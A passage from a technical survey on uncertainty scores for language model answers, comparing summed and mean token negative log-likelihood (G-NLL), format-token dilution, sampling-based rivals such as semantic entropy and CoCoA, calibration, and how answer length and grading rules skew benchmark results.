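Exponentiating gives a confidence of 0.508 for the whole call and 0.513 for the content tokens alone, so the nine format tokens barely change the sum, but they change the mean a lot. Dividing 0.676 by all twelve tokens gives 0.056, or a confidence of 0.945, whereas dividing 0.667 by the three content tokens gives 0.222, or a confidence of 0.801.

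Call B has content tokens with probabilities 0.95, 0.90 and 0.75, and only three format tokens, each again at 0.999. The table converts every score $s$ into the confidence $\exp(-s)$. For the maximum, the confidence is the probability of the least likely token.

| | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call A, all tokens | 0.508 | 0.945 | 0.60 |
| Call B, all tokens | 0.639 | 0.928 | 0.75 |
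| Call A, content tokens only | 0.513 | 0.801 | 0.60 |
| Call B, content tokens only | 0.641 | 0.862 | 0.75 |

The content of the two calls differs in a single choice, which has probability 0.60 in A and 0.75 in B, so B should score as more certain. It does under the sum, the maximum and the mean over content tokens. The mean over all tokens ranks A as more certain, only because A has more punctuation.

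### Near-certain tokens dilute a mean

Let $n$ content tokens have a total negative log-likelihood of $S_C$, and add $k$ format tokens with a value of $\varepsilon$ each. Then

$$\text{sum} = S_C + k\varepsilon, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{S_C + k\varepsilon}{n + k}.$$

As $k$ grows, the mean approaches $\varepsilon$ regardless of $S_C$, so a long enough wrapper of near-certain tokens makes any answer look near-certain. The sum rises by only $k\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is about 0.001 for a token with probability 0.999.

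A small change in the number of format tokens can make the mean rank these calls wrongly. If A had six format tokens, its mean would still rank it just behind B, but a seventh would reverse the order. B would need 224 more format tokens than A for the sum to rank the calls wrongly. Very long templates can still affect the sum, even when every token in them is nearly certain, because a thousand tokens at probability 0.999 multiply the confidence by 0.37.

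Real function calls resemble the example. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, ran eight open models on a benchmark of such calls and found an average token probability of 0.97. The models were typically uncertain at fewer than five tokens in a call. The average probability was 0.71 on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google.

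Content tokens can dilute a mean just as brackets do. Models often write a name in several tokens, and the later ones are nearly certain once the first is there. Suppose the first of four tokens has probability 0.60 and the other three 0.999. The mean gives this name a confidence of 0.88, but gives a one-token name with probability 0.60 a confidence of only 0.60. The sum gives them 0.598 and 0.60. Restricting a mean to content tokens therefore reduces dilution but doesn't eliminate it.

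Dilution damages the ranking when some answers have a larger share of near-certain tokens than others, as A does. If every call had three content tokens and nine format tokens at 0.999, each mean would be the sum divided by twelve, so both scores would rank the answers in the same order. Platt scaling could then correct the inflated confidence values.

*Language Model Cascades* (2024) proposes a family of scores, each a chosen quantile of the token log-probabilities. The lowest quantile is the least probable token, and the paper recommends it for outputs in which most tokens are predictable but a few important ones are not. At higher quantiles, the predictable tokens dilute the score again. The median token of call A has probability 0.999 because nine of its twelve tokens are format, while the median of B lies between 0.95 and 0.999. A median score would therefore rank the calls wrongly,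 just as the mean does.

### Uncertain wording and layout lower a sum

A's nine format tokens could drop from 0.999 to 0.95 if the model gave slightly more probability to other spacing or quotation mark styles, neither of which affects what the call does. Alternatively, the format tokens could stay at 0.999 and the call could include one extra token with probability 0.20 whose alternatives all mean the same thing. The content tokens don't change in either case, so their sum still gives a confidence of 0.513.

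| Call A | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format tokens at 0.999 | 0.508 | 0.945 | 0.60 |
| Format tokens at 0.95 | 0.323 | 0.910 | 0.60 |
| Format tokens at 0.999, one extra wording token at 0.20 | 0.102 | 0.839 | 0.20 |

When the probabilities of the format tokens drop to 0.95, the confidence computed from the sum falls by more than a third, although the call is no more likely to be wrong. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) separates three things a model can be uncertain about: what kind of claim to make next, which words to use for it, and what the claim should say. Only the last kind of uncertainty suggests that the text may be false, but a sum of negative log-likelihoods includes all three.

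Adding tokens with probability 0.95 to the content tokens lowers the confidence computed from the sum from 0.513 to 0.323, but raises the confidence computed from the mean from 0.801 to 0.910. An extra token lowers the mean-based confidence only if its probability is below the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens already counted.

The wording token at 0.20 is below that level and hurts every score. Since greedy decoding picks the most probable token, a value of 0.20 means the model spreads its probability over at least five tokens. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (2025) warns that one unusual word can drag down even a length-normalized score when all later tokens are likely. Near-certain tokens do not affect the maximum, however many there are, but a single uncertain wording token can displace the content token that should have set its value. Here the maximum comes from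 the token at 0.20, so it reflects the choice of a synonym instead of the doubtful content token at 0.60.

This arithmetic assumes that the recorded probabilities are the model's own. Many systems use constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the required format and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. If the format allows only a quotation mark at some position, that token gets probability 1, even if the model gave it 0.70, and so adds 0 to the sum. But rescaling can also hide doubt about content. Suppose a field accepts only "yes" or "no", and the model gives 0.30 to "yes", 0.10 to "no" and 0.60 to "unclear". Constrained decoding records "yes" with probability 0.75. Alves and Vermeersch avoided this problem by running the finished text through the model again and taking the probabilities from the unconstrained distribution.

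### Dropping tokens from a sum can only raise confidence

Let $C$ be the set of positions that hold content tokens. The probability of the whole answer splits into two products,

$$p(y \mid x) = \underbrace{\prod_{t \in C} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}_{p_C} \cdot \underbrace{\prod_{t \notin C} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}_{p_F}.$$

No probability exceeds 1, so $p_F \le 1$ and $p_C \ge p(y \mid x)$. Removing any tokens from the sum therefore raises the confidence or leaves it unchanged. The same holds for the maximum, since the least probable token in a subset can't be less probable than the least probable token in the full set. The mean can move either way, and in call A it fell from 0.945 to 0.801.

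Whether dropping format tokens improves calibration depends on how the full product compares with accuracy. In a large batch of calls like A with format tokens at 0.95, the full product is 0.323 and the content product is 0.513. If half of these calls are right, dropping the format tokens reduces the gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.18 to 0.01. If only 30% are right, it widens the gap from 0.02 to 0.21. Ye and colleagues saw both outcomes in function calls, where dropping format tokens improved the sum's calibration on nine of ten test sets but worsened the maximum's on four.

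Better calibration therefore doesn't prove that the chosen tokens are the right ones. If the full product is too low, dropping tokens at random would also bring it closer to the accuracy, up to a point. Ranking is a better test because a uniform rise in confidence leaves it unchanged. The full sum is $S_C + S_F$, where $S_C$ and $S_F$ are the totals from the content and format tokens. Removing $S_F$ reverses the order of two answers only if their format totals differ by more than their content totals, and in the opposite direction. This rarely happens when the format tokens are near-certain, but if each has probability 0.95, five more of them in B than in A are enough to reverse the order.

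Even then, dropping the format tokens may not help. When a model misinterprets a request, it may assign lower probabilities to its format tokens as well as its content tokens. If so, $S_F$ carries some information about errors, and removing it could make the ranking worse.

### What the product over selected tokens means

Every factor in the content product $p_C$ is still conditional on all earlier tokens, including the format tokens. Herbold and Lemmerich define the probability of a stretch of text given everything before it, and note that the products for several separate stretches can be multiplied together. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) scores a single claim within a longer text by multiplying the probabilities of the claim's own tokens.

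$p_C$ can differ widely from the marginal probability of the content, which is the probability that the model gives this content in any format, summed over every way of presenting it. Suppose someone asks which animal is the giraffe's closest living relative. The model begins with "an" with probability 0.55 or "a" with probability 0.45. After "an" it writes "okapi" with probability 0.98, and after "a" it always names another animal, such as "zebra". The greedy answer is "an okapi". If we count only the noun as content, $p_C$ is 0.98, but the marginal probability of "okapi" is $0.55 \times 0.98 \approx 0.54$.

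In information theory, the first number is a causally conditioned probability. *Directed Information* (2026), a monograph on how one sequence influences another over time, defines a causally conditioned distribution as a product in which each element of one sequence depends on the past of both. If the format tokens and their positions are fixed, the products for all possible contents add up to 1, so this is a proper probability distribution. Multiplying the causally conditioned probability of the content by that of the format gives their joint probability, as in the formula for $p_C$ and $p_F$.

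The product also differs from the ordinary conditional probability of the content given the format, which uses later format tokens as evidence about earlier content. Suppose a model names Paris with probability 0.6 and Lyon with probability 0.4. It then ends the sentence with probability 0.9 after Paris and 0.3 after Lyon, and otherwise adds a remark in brackets. For the answer "Paris" followed by a full stop, $p_C$ is 0.6, but the conditional probability of Paris given that the sentence ended there is $0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12) = 0.82$. This conditional probability can't be computed from the tokens of one greedy answer, because it also depends on the probabilities of the alternative answer.

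So $p_C$ measures how strongly the model favoured each content token given the text it had already written, including the wrapper. Uncertainty that the earlier text has already settled doesn't lower these probabilities, so if the doubt about a fact shows up before the first selected token, the score misses it completely.

Selecting content tokens doesn't remove uncertainty about wording from the content tokens themselves, either. In the Titanic example, "15" had probability 0.50 as the first token of the date. If "April" had probability 0.35 because the model might have written "April 15, 1912", much of the apparent doubt concerns the order of day and month. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) corrects for this by adding up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin some wording of the same answer:

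$$P_{\text{mass}}(t; c) = \sum_{v \in S_c} p(v \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $S_c$ contains the first tokens of the different wordings of answer $c$. Here the sum would be at least 0.85. A good first token doesn't guarantee a good answer, however, since "April" can also begin "April 14". The paper examined cases in which a model gave the right answer substantial probability at this step but still wrote a wrong one. In about 80% of them, the first token did match some wording of the right answer, and the text went wrong later. A score that takes only the first content token would look in the wrong place for most of these errors.

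### Decisions hidden in format tokens

In the okapi example, the word "an" determines which animal the model names. Any list of unimportant words would include "an", and removing it raises the confidence from 0.54 to 0.98.

Punctuation can do the same in a function call. Ye and colleagues describe a request for the values of two Rodin sculptures, with a function that accepts a sculpture's name and an artist. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, called it correctly for *The Thinker*, but for *The Kiss* it added a third argument, `year=1882`, which made the answer wrong. The model was less certain at "year" than at most other tokens. But it had already written a comma after the artist's name instead of closing the bracket, so another argument had to follow. The second most likely token, "specific", would have been no better.

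Suppose another model makes the same mistake but gives the comma a probability of 0.55 and the closing bracket 0.45, with every later token above 0.99. A score that counts names and values but skips punctuation would make the call look nearly certain. Ye and colleagues therefore count commas and closing brackets as content where they determine how many arguments or calls there are.

The model's response to this request also includes a call for events in French history, which contains the token `=["`. Uncertainty about this token was noticeable, but the main alternative had a single quotation mark, which the program treats the same way. If the main alternative had lacked the bracket, the choice would have been between a list and a single value, and a wrong choice could have made the call fail. Whether a token is content therefore depends on what the model might have written instead, so its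 appearance alone isn't enough to tell.

In ordinary prose, the first word of an answer often states the decision. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT on yes-or-no questions, and the first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of GPT-4's answers and 98.40% of ChatGPT's. The explanation that followed had to fit that word, even when the word was wrong. If "Yes" has probability 0.55 and each of the forty tokens of explanation has probability 0.98, the mean negative log-likelihood, converted to a probability, gives a confidence of 0.97, because the explanation dilutes the uncertainty about "Yes". The sum gives 0.25, because the small uncertainties about wording add up. The maximum gives 0.55, the probability of "Yes". A filter that discarded "Yes" as a conversational opening would remove the token that shows this uncertainty. If a model reasons before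 answering, the reasoning may already determine the answer, and "Yes" is then nearly certain.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for such decisions experimentally in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. At each token of an answer from GPT-3.5, they tried the alternatives with a probability of at least 5%, let the model finish the text 30 times from each one, and recorded the final answers. In one arithmetic problem, the most common final answer was \$3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis after "weekly consumption" and \$504 if it wrote "by" instead. The parenthesis only introduced an unnecessary remark, so few people would have marked it as content.

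This procedure identifies which tokens change the outcome, and it doesn't rely on their appearance to do so. However, it doesn't show which outcome is right. It also required generating about a million tokens per answer, which cost roughly two dollars with GPT-3.5. Sampling ten answers for semantic entropy costs far less, so a score that is supposed to need only one greedy answer has to pick its tokens by a simpler rule.

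## Benchmark comparisons on question answering

G-NLL is useful if it separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as scores that take more computation. Aichberger and colleagues tested this on over 3,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, over 3,600 Google search questions from NQ-Open, and over 300 elementary arithmetic word problems from SVAMP. Each model answered every question twice, once in a short phrase and once in a full sentence.

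The six models were the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion, and Falcon Mamba with 7 billion. Falcon Mamba is a state-space model, whereas Llama and most other language models are transformers.

The researchers tested how well each score predicted whether the greedy answer was right. They compared G-NLL with predictive entropy, semantic entropy, length-normalized versions of both, and discrete semantic entropy, which counts how many sampled answers share each meaning and ignores their probabilities. These other scores each used ten sampled answers per question. The researchers tuned the sampling temperature for them on held-out questions from each dataset, whereas G-NLL has no setting to tune.

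The researchers graded short-phrase answers both by word overlap with a reference answer and by asking Llama 3.1 70B to judge them. They graded full-sentence answers only with the Llama judge. Six models and three combinations of format and grading make 18 settings, and the AUROC for each setting is an average over the three question sets.

### G-NLL against ten sampled answers

G-NLL had an average AUROC of 0.721 over all 18 settings. Discrete semantic entropy was next best at 0.707, followed by ordinary semantic entropy at 0.690 and predictive entropy at 0.677. Out of every thousand pairs of one right and one wrong answer, G-NLL correctly ordered about 14 more than discrete semantic entropy did.

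G-NLL came first in 13 settings, but its lead over the best rival was statistically significant in only five of them. The practical gain was also small. When the researchers discarded the least certain 20% of answers, 72.9% of the remaining answers were right with G-NLL and 72.0% with length-normalized predictive entropy, the best rival on this measure. These results are good evidence that one greedy answer can work as well as ten samples, but weaker evidence that it works better.

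G-NLL lost in all three settings with the instruction-tuned 70B model, which accounts for three of its five losses. The largest gap was on full sentences, where G-NLL scored 0.562 and discrete semantic entropy scored 0.600. The other two losses were on full sentences from the two versions of Falcon Mamba. Instruction tuning alone does not explain the losses, because G-NLL won in all three settings with the instruction-tuned 8B model.

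### From short phrases to full sentences

G-NLL did much worse on sentences than on phrases. For the pretrained 8B model, with the same judge grading both formats, AUROC fell from 0.726 to 0.649. The extra words probably explain the drop. If a model answers "The Titanic sank on 15 April 1912" instead of just the date, G-NLL also includes any uncertainty about how to begin the sentence and which verb to use. Aichberger and colleagues suggest that G-NLL is strong on short phrases because it captures the part of the output containing the fact.

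However, the extra words can't fully explain the drop, because discrete semantic entropy fell even further for the same model, from 0.719 to 0.600. It uses no token probabilities, so doubt about wording can't add to it in this way. The table shows the averages over the six models.

| Answer format and grading | Discrete semantic entropy | Mean NLL | G-NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short phrase, word overlap | 0.807 | 0.815 | 0.826 |
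| Short phrase, model as judge | 0.709 | 0.713 | 0.720 |
| Full sentence, model as judge | 0.606 | 0.547 | 0.617 |

When the judge graded the answers, G-NLL and discrete semantic entropy both scored about 0.10 lower on sentences than on short phrases. This shared drop could have causes other than wording. A model may give a different answer when it has to write a sentence, the judge may make more mistakes on sentences, and sampled sentences are harder to group by meaning. Changing only the grading rule had about as large an effect as changing the format, since G-NLL scored 0.826 with word overlap and 0.720 with the judge on the same short phrases.

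How far AUROC falls also depends on the questions. For the pretrained 8B model, G-NLL's AUROC dropped only from 0.722 to 0.704 on TriviaQA, but from 0.772 to 0.669 on SVAMP and from 0.683 to 0.573 on NQ-Open. On NQ-Open sentences, G-NLL averaged 0.55 over the six models and discrete semantic entropy averaged 0.56, so neither was much better than chance.

### The sum against the mean

Comparing the sum with the mean gives clearer evidence about the effect of surrounding words, because both scores use the same greedy answers and grades. The sum had a higher AUROC in all 18 settings, by only about 0.01 on short phrases but by 0.07 on average on full sentences. For the pretrained 8B model on sentences, the sum had an AUROC of 0.649 and the mean had 0.532, which is close to chance.

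Aichberger and colleagues attribute this to dilution, the same effect that made a doubtful function call with extra punctuation look nearly certain when its token scores were averaged. The few improbable tokens carry most of the information about errors, and an answer written as a sentence has more near-certain tokens around them than one written as a phrase.

Dilution may not account for the whole gap. A sum grows with the number of tokens, so it would also beat a mean if longer answers were wrong more often, even if the individual token probabilities were uninformative. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

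Nguyen and colleagues also found that the sum performed better overall. Across their 15 combinations of model and question set, the negative log-likelihood of the most likely answer had an average AUROC of 0.715 when summed over tokens and 0.646 when averaged over them. Averaging did better only with Gemma 7B, but it did so on all three question sets, so the best choice can differ between models even when the questions are the same.

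### Searching for a more likely answer

If G-NLL works because it approximates the probability of the most likely answer, a better search should improve it. On TriviaQA, beam search improved it slightly. Aichberger and colleagues also repeated the full comparison using answers from a beam search that kept five partial answers, and scored each answer by its own negative log-likelihood.

On short phrases, the average AUROC rose slightly, from 0.826 to 0.832 with word overlap and from 0.720 to 0.723 with the judge. On full sentences, it fell from 0.617 to 0.572. Part of this fall is probably because beam search changes the answers being scored. The AUROC of discrete semantic entropy also fell, but only half as much, from 0.606 to 0.583.

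Later work found that beam search can also make the score less reliable on short answers. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda et al., 2026) compared greedy answers with the top beam-search answers on six question sets, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 8B. The summed negative log-likelihood had a lower prediction rejection ratio with beam-search answers on five of the six models. For the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio dropped from 0.344 to 0.174. On these tests, negative log-likelihood was often a better guide to correctness for greedy answers than for beam-search answers.

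### PRO and the case for several answers

Nguyen and colleagues object that scoring a single answer ignores other plausible ones, which can make the score overconfident. Their alternative, PRO ("probability only"), uses several answers to compute the lower bound they derived for predictive entropy.

PRO generates ten answers with diverse beam search, which encourages the candidates to differ. It computes the probability of each complete answer and discards those below a threshold $\alpha$. The bound uses the remaining $K$ answers, so $K$ varies by question. PRO does not compare the meanings of the answers, so it does not need the second model that semantic entropy uses. The researchers tuned $\alpha$ separately for each model and question set, and suggest 0.4 when no labelled examples are available.

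The comparison covered five open models from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Falcon families on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SciQ, a set of science questions. PRO was best or tied for best in 11 of the 15 model-dataset combinations. Its mean AUROC was 0.739, compared with 0.715 for the single most likely answer, 0.709 for semantic density and 0.618 for semantic entropy. Semantic density measures how closely the sampled answers agree in meaning with the one being scored.

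The tuned thresholds weaken the argument that one answer is not enough. Two different answers can't both have a probability above 0.5, so a threshold above 0.5 keeps at most one answer. The tuned threshold was above 0.5 in five of the 15 combinations, and in those five PRO was never more than 0.002 better than the single answer.

The researchers also ran PRO with a fixed number of answers on TriviaQA:

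| Model | One answer | Two answers | Ten answers | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.806 | 0.803 | 0.788 | 0.819 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.812 | 0.834 | 0.813 | 0.841 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.684 | 0.795 | 0.806 | 0.802 |

Ten answers did not do best for any of the three models, even though the bound gets closer to predictive entropy with every answer added. This suggests that the gain does not come from measuring entropy more accurately. For Gemma 2B, every number of answers above one made the score worse. A second answer helped a lot with Llama 2 13B, where the single answer performed unusually badly. The results support using a second or third answer for some models, but this requires generating more text and labelling about a hundred examples to find out which ones benefit.

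The grading rule also affects the comparison. With Gemma 7B on SciQ, PRO led the single answer by 0.031 under the most lenient rule for accepting an answer and by 0.009 under the strictest.

### Newer models and stronger rivals

The original experiments compared G-NLL only with forms of entropy. Methods that compare the greedy answer with sampled alternatives have since become stronger competitors. Fadeeva and colleagues tested several of these methods with the *LM-Polygraph* software. They used its prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random ordering of the answers and 1 for a perfect one. Their six question sets cover trivia, web questions, reading comprehension and multiple choice, with answers of at most 20 tokens.

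Dissimilarity, one of these methods, samples ten answers, uses a smaller language model to score how much each differs in meaning from the greedy answer, and averages the scores. If the scores were 0 for the same meaning and 1 for any other, their average would estimate one minus the probability of the greedy answer's meaning. That probability is close to the maximum cluster probability, which Aichberger and colleagues derived but did not test. CoCoA, another method, multiplies dissimilarity by the negative log-likelihood of the greedy answer.

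The table gives the prediction rejection ratio, averaged over the six question sets. The column for the sum is G-NLL under another name.

| Model | Sum | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Dissimilarity | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 0.410 | 0.452 | 0.414 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| Llama 3.1 8B instruct | 0.344 | 0.323 | 0.376 | 0.379 | 0.404 |
| Gemma 3 4B base | 0.471 | 0.525 | 0.401 | 0.630 | 0.587 |
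| Gemma 3 4B instruct | 0.292 | 0.288 | 0.293 | 0.206 | 0.314 |
| Qwen 3 8B base | 0.376 | 0.372 | 0.319 | 0.477 | 0.461 |
| Qwen 3 8B instruct | 0.289 | 0.276 | 0.299 | 0.327 | 0.334 |

The sum and semantic entropy perform about equally well overall. The sum is clearly better on two base models, and semantic entropy is slightly better on the other four, mostly by less than the margin of error. This agrees with the modest lead in the original experiments. The sum needs only one answer.

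Dissimilarity beat the sum on five of the six models, often by a wide margin. On the base version of Gemma 3 4B, its AUROC was 0.836, compared with 0.763 for the sum. It did worse than the sum on the instruction-tuned Gemma model, mainly because it was nearly useless on the multiple-choice questions, probably because the model gave the same choice in almost every sample. If ten sampled answers are identical, their dissimilarity is the same whether the model gives that answer a probability of 0.95 or 0.999, but the sum differs.

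CoCoA beat the sum on all six models, so comparing answers adds information that the greedy answer's probability lacks. It also beat dissimilarity on all three instruction-tuned models, which suggests that the probability also adds information to the comparison.

Fadeeva and colleagues improved the dissimilarity score on every model by replacing the random samples with ten beam search candidates, weighted by their probabilities. Random sampling wastes samples on duplicates when answers are short. For greedy answers of two to four tokens, about 30 to 50% of the samples from the Gemma base model repeated an earlier one.

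### When perplexity beats the sum

These results also only partly support the case against length normalization. Perplexity, which ranks answers in the same order as mean negative log-likelihood, clearly beat the sum on the base versions of Llama and Gemma. The sum was slightly ahead on the other four models.

The results vary more between question sets than between models. On TriviaQA, the sum beat perplexity with all six models. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two passages, perplexity did much better than the sum with all three base models. With Gemma, perplexity had a prediction rejection ratio of 0.527 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.274 for the sum. HotpotQA accounts for most of perplexity's lead in the averages for Llama and Gemma.

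The prompts may explain this. HotpotQA was the only one of the six sets whose prompt contained no worked examples. Without them, a base model has nothing to show it where a short answer should stop, so it may write the answer and continue with unrelated text until it reaches the 20-token limit. Each uncertain token in that continuation raises the sum, even though it has no bearing on the answer. The prompts for the instruction-tuned models explicitly requested a short answer, and with those models the sum and perplexity were almost equal on HotpotQA.

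If this explanation is right, surrounding words can distort either score. Near-certain words probably diluted the mean in the full sentences of the G-NLL experiments, and a varying amount of uncertain text probably inflated the sum in the HotpotQA answers. The sum had a large lead over perplexity in the older *LM-Polygraph* result on conversational questions, but this did not fully carry over to the newer models. Perplexity was slightly ahead with the three base models, and the sum was slightly ahead with the three instruction-tuned ones.

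*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) gives more support to the sum on instruction-tuned models. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.796, compared with 0.752 for perplexity. Sequence probability scored higher than perplexity in all four test settings. Semantic density was the best of the 16 methods in the main setting, with 0.872.

### How G-NLL ranks in other comparisons from 2026

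*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) included G-NLL by name in tests on five models from the Phi, Mistral and Granite families, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The tests used up to 1,000 questions from each of six datasets, without the supporting passages, to make the questions harder. For each question, a language model judged an answer sampled from the tested model at a temperature of 0.1, which will usually but not always match the greedy answer.

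Three scores that compare sampled answers had a higher overall AUROC than G-NLL. The best of them builds a network of similarities between the sampled answers and uses it to estimate the number of different meanings. Unlike ordinary semantic entropy, the other two estimate entropy while allowing for meanings missing from a small sample. Ten samples often miss some of the answers a model could give, so part of G-NLL's earlier advantage over semantic entropy may come from poor estimates of that entropy.

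Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, reached a similar conclusion after comparing 21 methods on the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 models. Two scores that measure agreement among sampled answers performed best overall on trivia, arithmetic and programming problems. The performance of the other methods depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned before answering.

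The main reason to use G-NLL on short answers is therefore that it takes less compute. It performs about as well as semantic entropy. The best current methods rank answers better, but they require generating several answers and usually a second model to compare them. A system that already generates several candidates has little reason to rely on G-NLL alone.

### Calibration remains mostly untested

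Aichberger et al., Nguyen et al., Fadeeva et al., and McCabe and Huang measure only how well the scores rank answers. Their experiments don't show whether answers with $\exp(-\text{G-NLL}) = 0.7$ are right 70% of the time, or how much a fitted rescaling would help.

Figures from *ECUAS$_n$* (2026) illustrate that good ranking doesn't guarantee good calibration. The paper reports both measures for a confidence score labeled "Seq. Post.", apparently short for sequence posterior.

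| Model | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.824 | 0.030 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.840 | 0.046 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.809 | 0.151 |

The score ranks answers almost equally well for all three models, but its expected calibration error (ECE) is five times as large for GLM-4.6V-Flash as for Qwen3.5 4B. These ECE values don't carry over directly to $\exp(-\text{G-NLL})$, because a posterior can be normalized over a set of candidate answers, which changes the confidence values. But since calibration can differ this much between models, anyone who needs a probability and not just a ranking has to check it for each model.

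## Audits: how much of the score is answer length

Adding tokens to an answer can never lower its G-NLL, because no token has a probability above 1. G-NLL equals the number of tokens times their mean NLL. If every token has probability 0.95, a five-token answer scores 0.26 and a twenty-token answer scores 1.03. Part of the score's success on benchmarks could therefore come from length alone. Counting tokens requires no access to probabilities, so a probability score is worth having only if it ranks answers better than length does.

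The maximum token NLL also depends on length, because a longer answer has more chances to include an improbable token. If each token independently has a 1% chance of falling below probability 0.3, a 10-token answer contains such a token about 10% of the time, and a 100-token answer about 63% of the time.

### When length signals error

Growth with length is a fault in a score only if longer answers are no more likely to be wrong. In translation, the length of the output mostly follows the length of the source sentence, so a score that rises with length flags long sentences whether or not the model translated them badly. For worked solutions to arithmetic problems, the summed negative log-likelihood should rise with length, because each added step can introduce an error. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a five-step solution is right 77% of the time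 and a twenty-step solution only 36% of the time.

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, measured both trends on translation, on one-sentence news summaries from the XSum dataset, and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They took 2,000 examples from each dataset, rescaled each score and the output quality, and fitted a straight line to each as a function of output length. The slopes below are for Llama 3.1 8B.

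| Task | Sum | Mean NLL | Output quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| German-to-English translation | +0.445 | −0.076 | −0.027 |
| News summaries | +0.142 | −0.261 | +0.062 |
| Arithmetic word problems | +0.418 | −0.109 | −0.277 |

On translation, the summed negative log-likelihood rises steeply with answer length, while quality hardly changes. On arithmetic, longer answers are less accurate, so an uncertainty score should rise with length. The sum does rise, but the mean falls, because later tokens in a long output are often easier to predict. Dividing by length therefore doesn't make the score independent of length.

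Vashurin and colleagues treat translation quality as independent of length, which is a simplification. Of the 72 slopes of quality against length that they report (for three quality measures, three models and eight translation sets), 45 are statistically significant at the 5% level. But none exceeds 0.18 in size, whereas the slopes for the sum range from 0.20 to 0.63. The sum's trend with length probably helps explain why perplexity beat it on translation in the *LM-Polygraph* tests.

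The problem has also come up in model cascades, where a small model answers first and passes the question to a larger one if its confidence is too low. If the confidence score is a sum over tokens, long outputs tend to fail the threshold just because they are long. Gupta and colleagues studied such systems in *Language Model Cascades*. Vashurin and colleagues credit them with warning that dividing by length can overcorrect and penalize short outputs instead.

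### Grading rules that favour short answers

A benchmark can make longer answers look worse even when they aren't, because many automatic grading rules depend on length, as the uncertainty score does.

ROUGE-L, a common word-overlap measure, finds the longest sequence of words that an answer and a reference share in the same order, allowing gaps. Its F1 version is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{words in the shared sequence}}{\text{words in the answer} + \text{words in the reference}}.$$

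Suppose the reference answer is "15 April 1912" and the benchmark accepts anything with an F1 above 0.5.

| Answer | Actually right? | F1 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Titanic sank on 15 April 1912 | Yes | 0.60 | Right |
| The Titanic sank in the North Atlantic on 15 April 1912 | Yes | 0.43 | Wrong |
| 14 April 1912 | No | 0.67 | Right |

The grading rule marks a correct answer wrong because it mentions the ocean, and marks a wrong date correct because the answer is short. G-NLL is likely to be higher for the long answer than for the short one, so both grading mistakes make G-NLL look better at detecting errors than it is.

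Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derived a more general version of the formula for random label errors. Let $a$ be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, $b$ the share labelled wrong that really are wrong, and $A$ the true AUROC. If the errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score, their formula simplifies to

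$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (a + b - 1)(A - 0.5).$$

The factor $a + b - 1$ is the same for every uncertainty score, so the ranking of the methods stays the same on average if $a + b > 1$.

This protection disappears if something influences both the score and the grading errors. For example, if half the answers in a batch are short, half are long, and half of each group are right, then length doesn't predict correctness and its true AUROC is 0.5. If the grading rule rejects a fifth of the correct long answers and accepts a fifth of the wrong short ones, only 10% of the labels are wrong, but 60% of the answers labelled right are now short, against 40% of those labelled wrong. The measured AUROC of length rises to 0.60, and any score that grows with length gets some of the same increase. If the rule erred in the other direction, such scores would look worse than they are.

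Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods with seven correctness functions. They used four models of about seven billion parameters (Falcon, Qwen2.5 and two versions of Mistral) and four question sets (TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA). The models answered in a single brief sentence, using greedy decoding. Changing only the correctness function changed the ranking of the uncertainty methods. The summed negative log-likelihood, perplexity and classifiers trained on the models' internal activations moved the most.

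They also tested token count and character count as uncertainty scores. Length was competitive with the real methods when answers were graded by word overlap or by comparing numerical representations of the texts. It came last when a language model judged the answers, so most of its apparent skill came from the grading rules.

To accept this conclusion, we need some reason to trust the judges more than the word-overlap scores. Four people rated each of 450 Qwen2.5 answers to questions from three of the datasets. Two model-based judges agreed best with the human ratings: Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, prompted to compare each answer with the reference, and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts are consistent. Both showed no dependence on answer length, unlike ROUGE-L F1, whose agreement with the human ratings also changed greatly with the cut-off.

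The recall version of ROUGE-L counts only how much of the reference appears in the answer, so extra words don't lower it. However, a model can score well by listing several candidate answers. Santilli and colleagues prefer to use a model as the judge, after checking it against human ratings for each new task. They also warn that length may not be the only thing that affects both the uncertainty score and the correctness score. Rare words, for example, can raise a model's uncertainty and lower an answer's overlap with the reference. A judge's mistakes could also correlate with an uncertainty score if the same model produced both.

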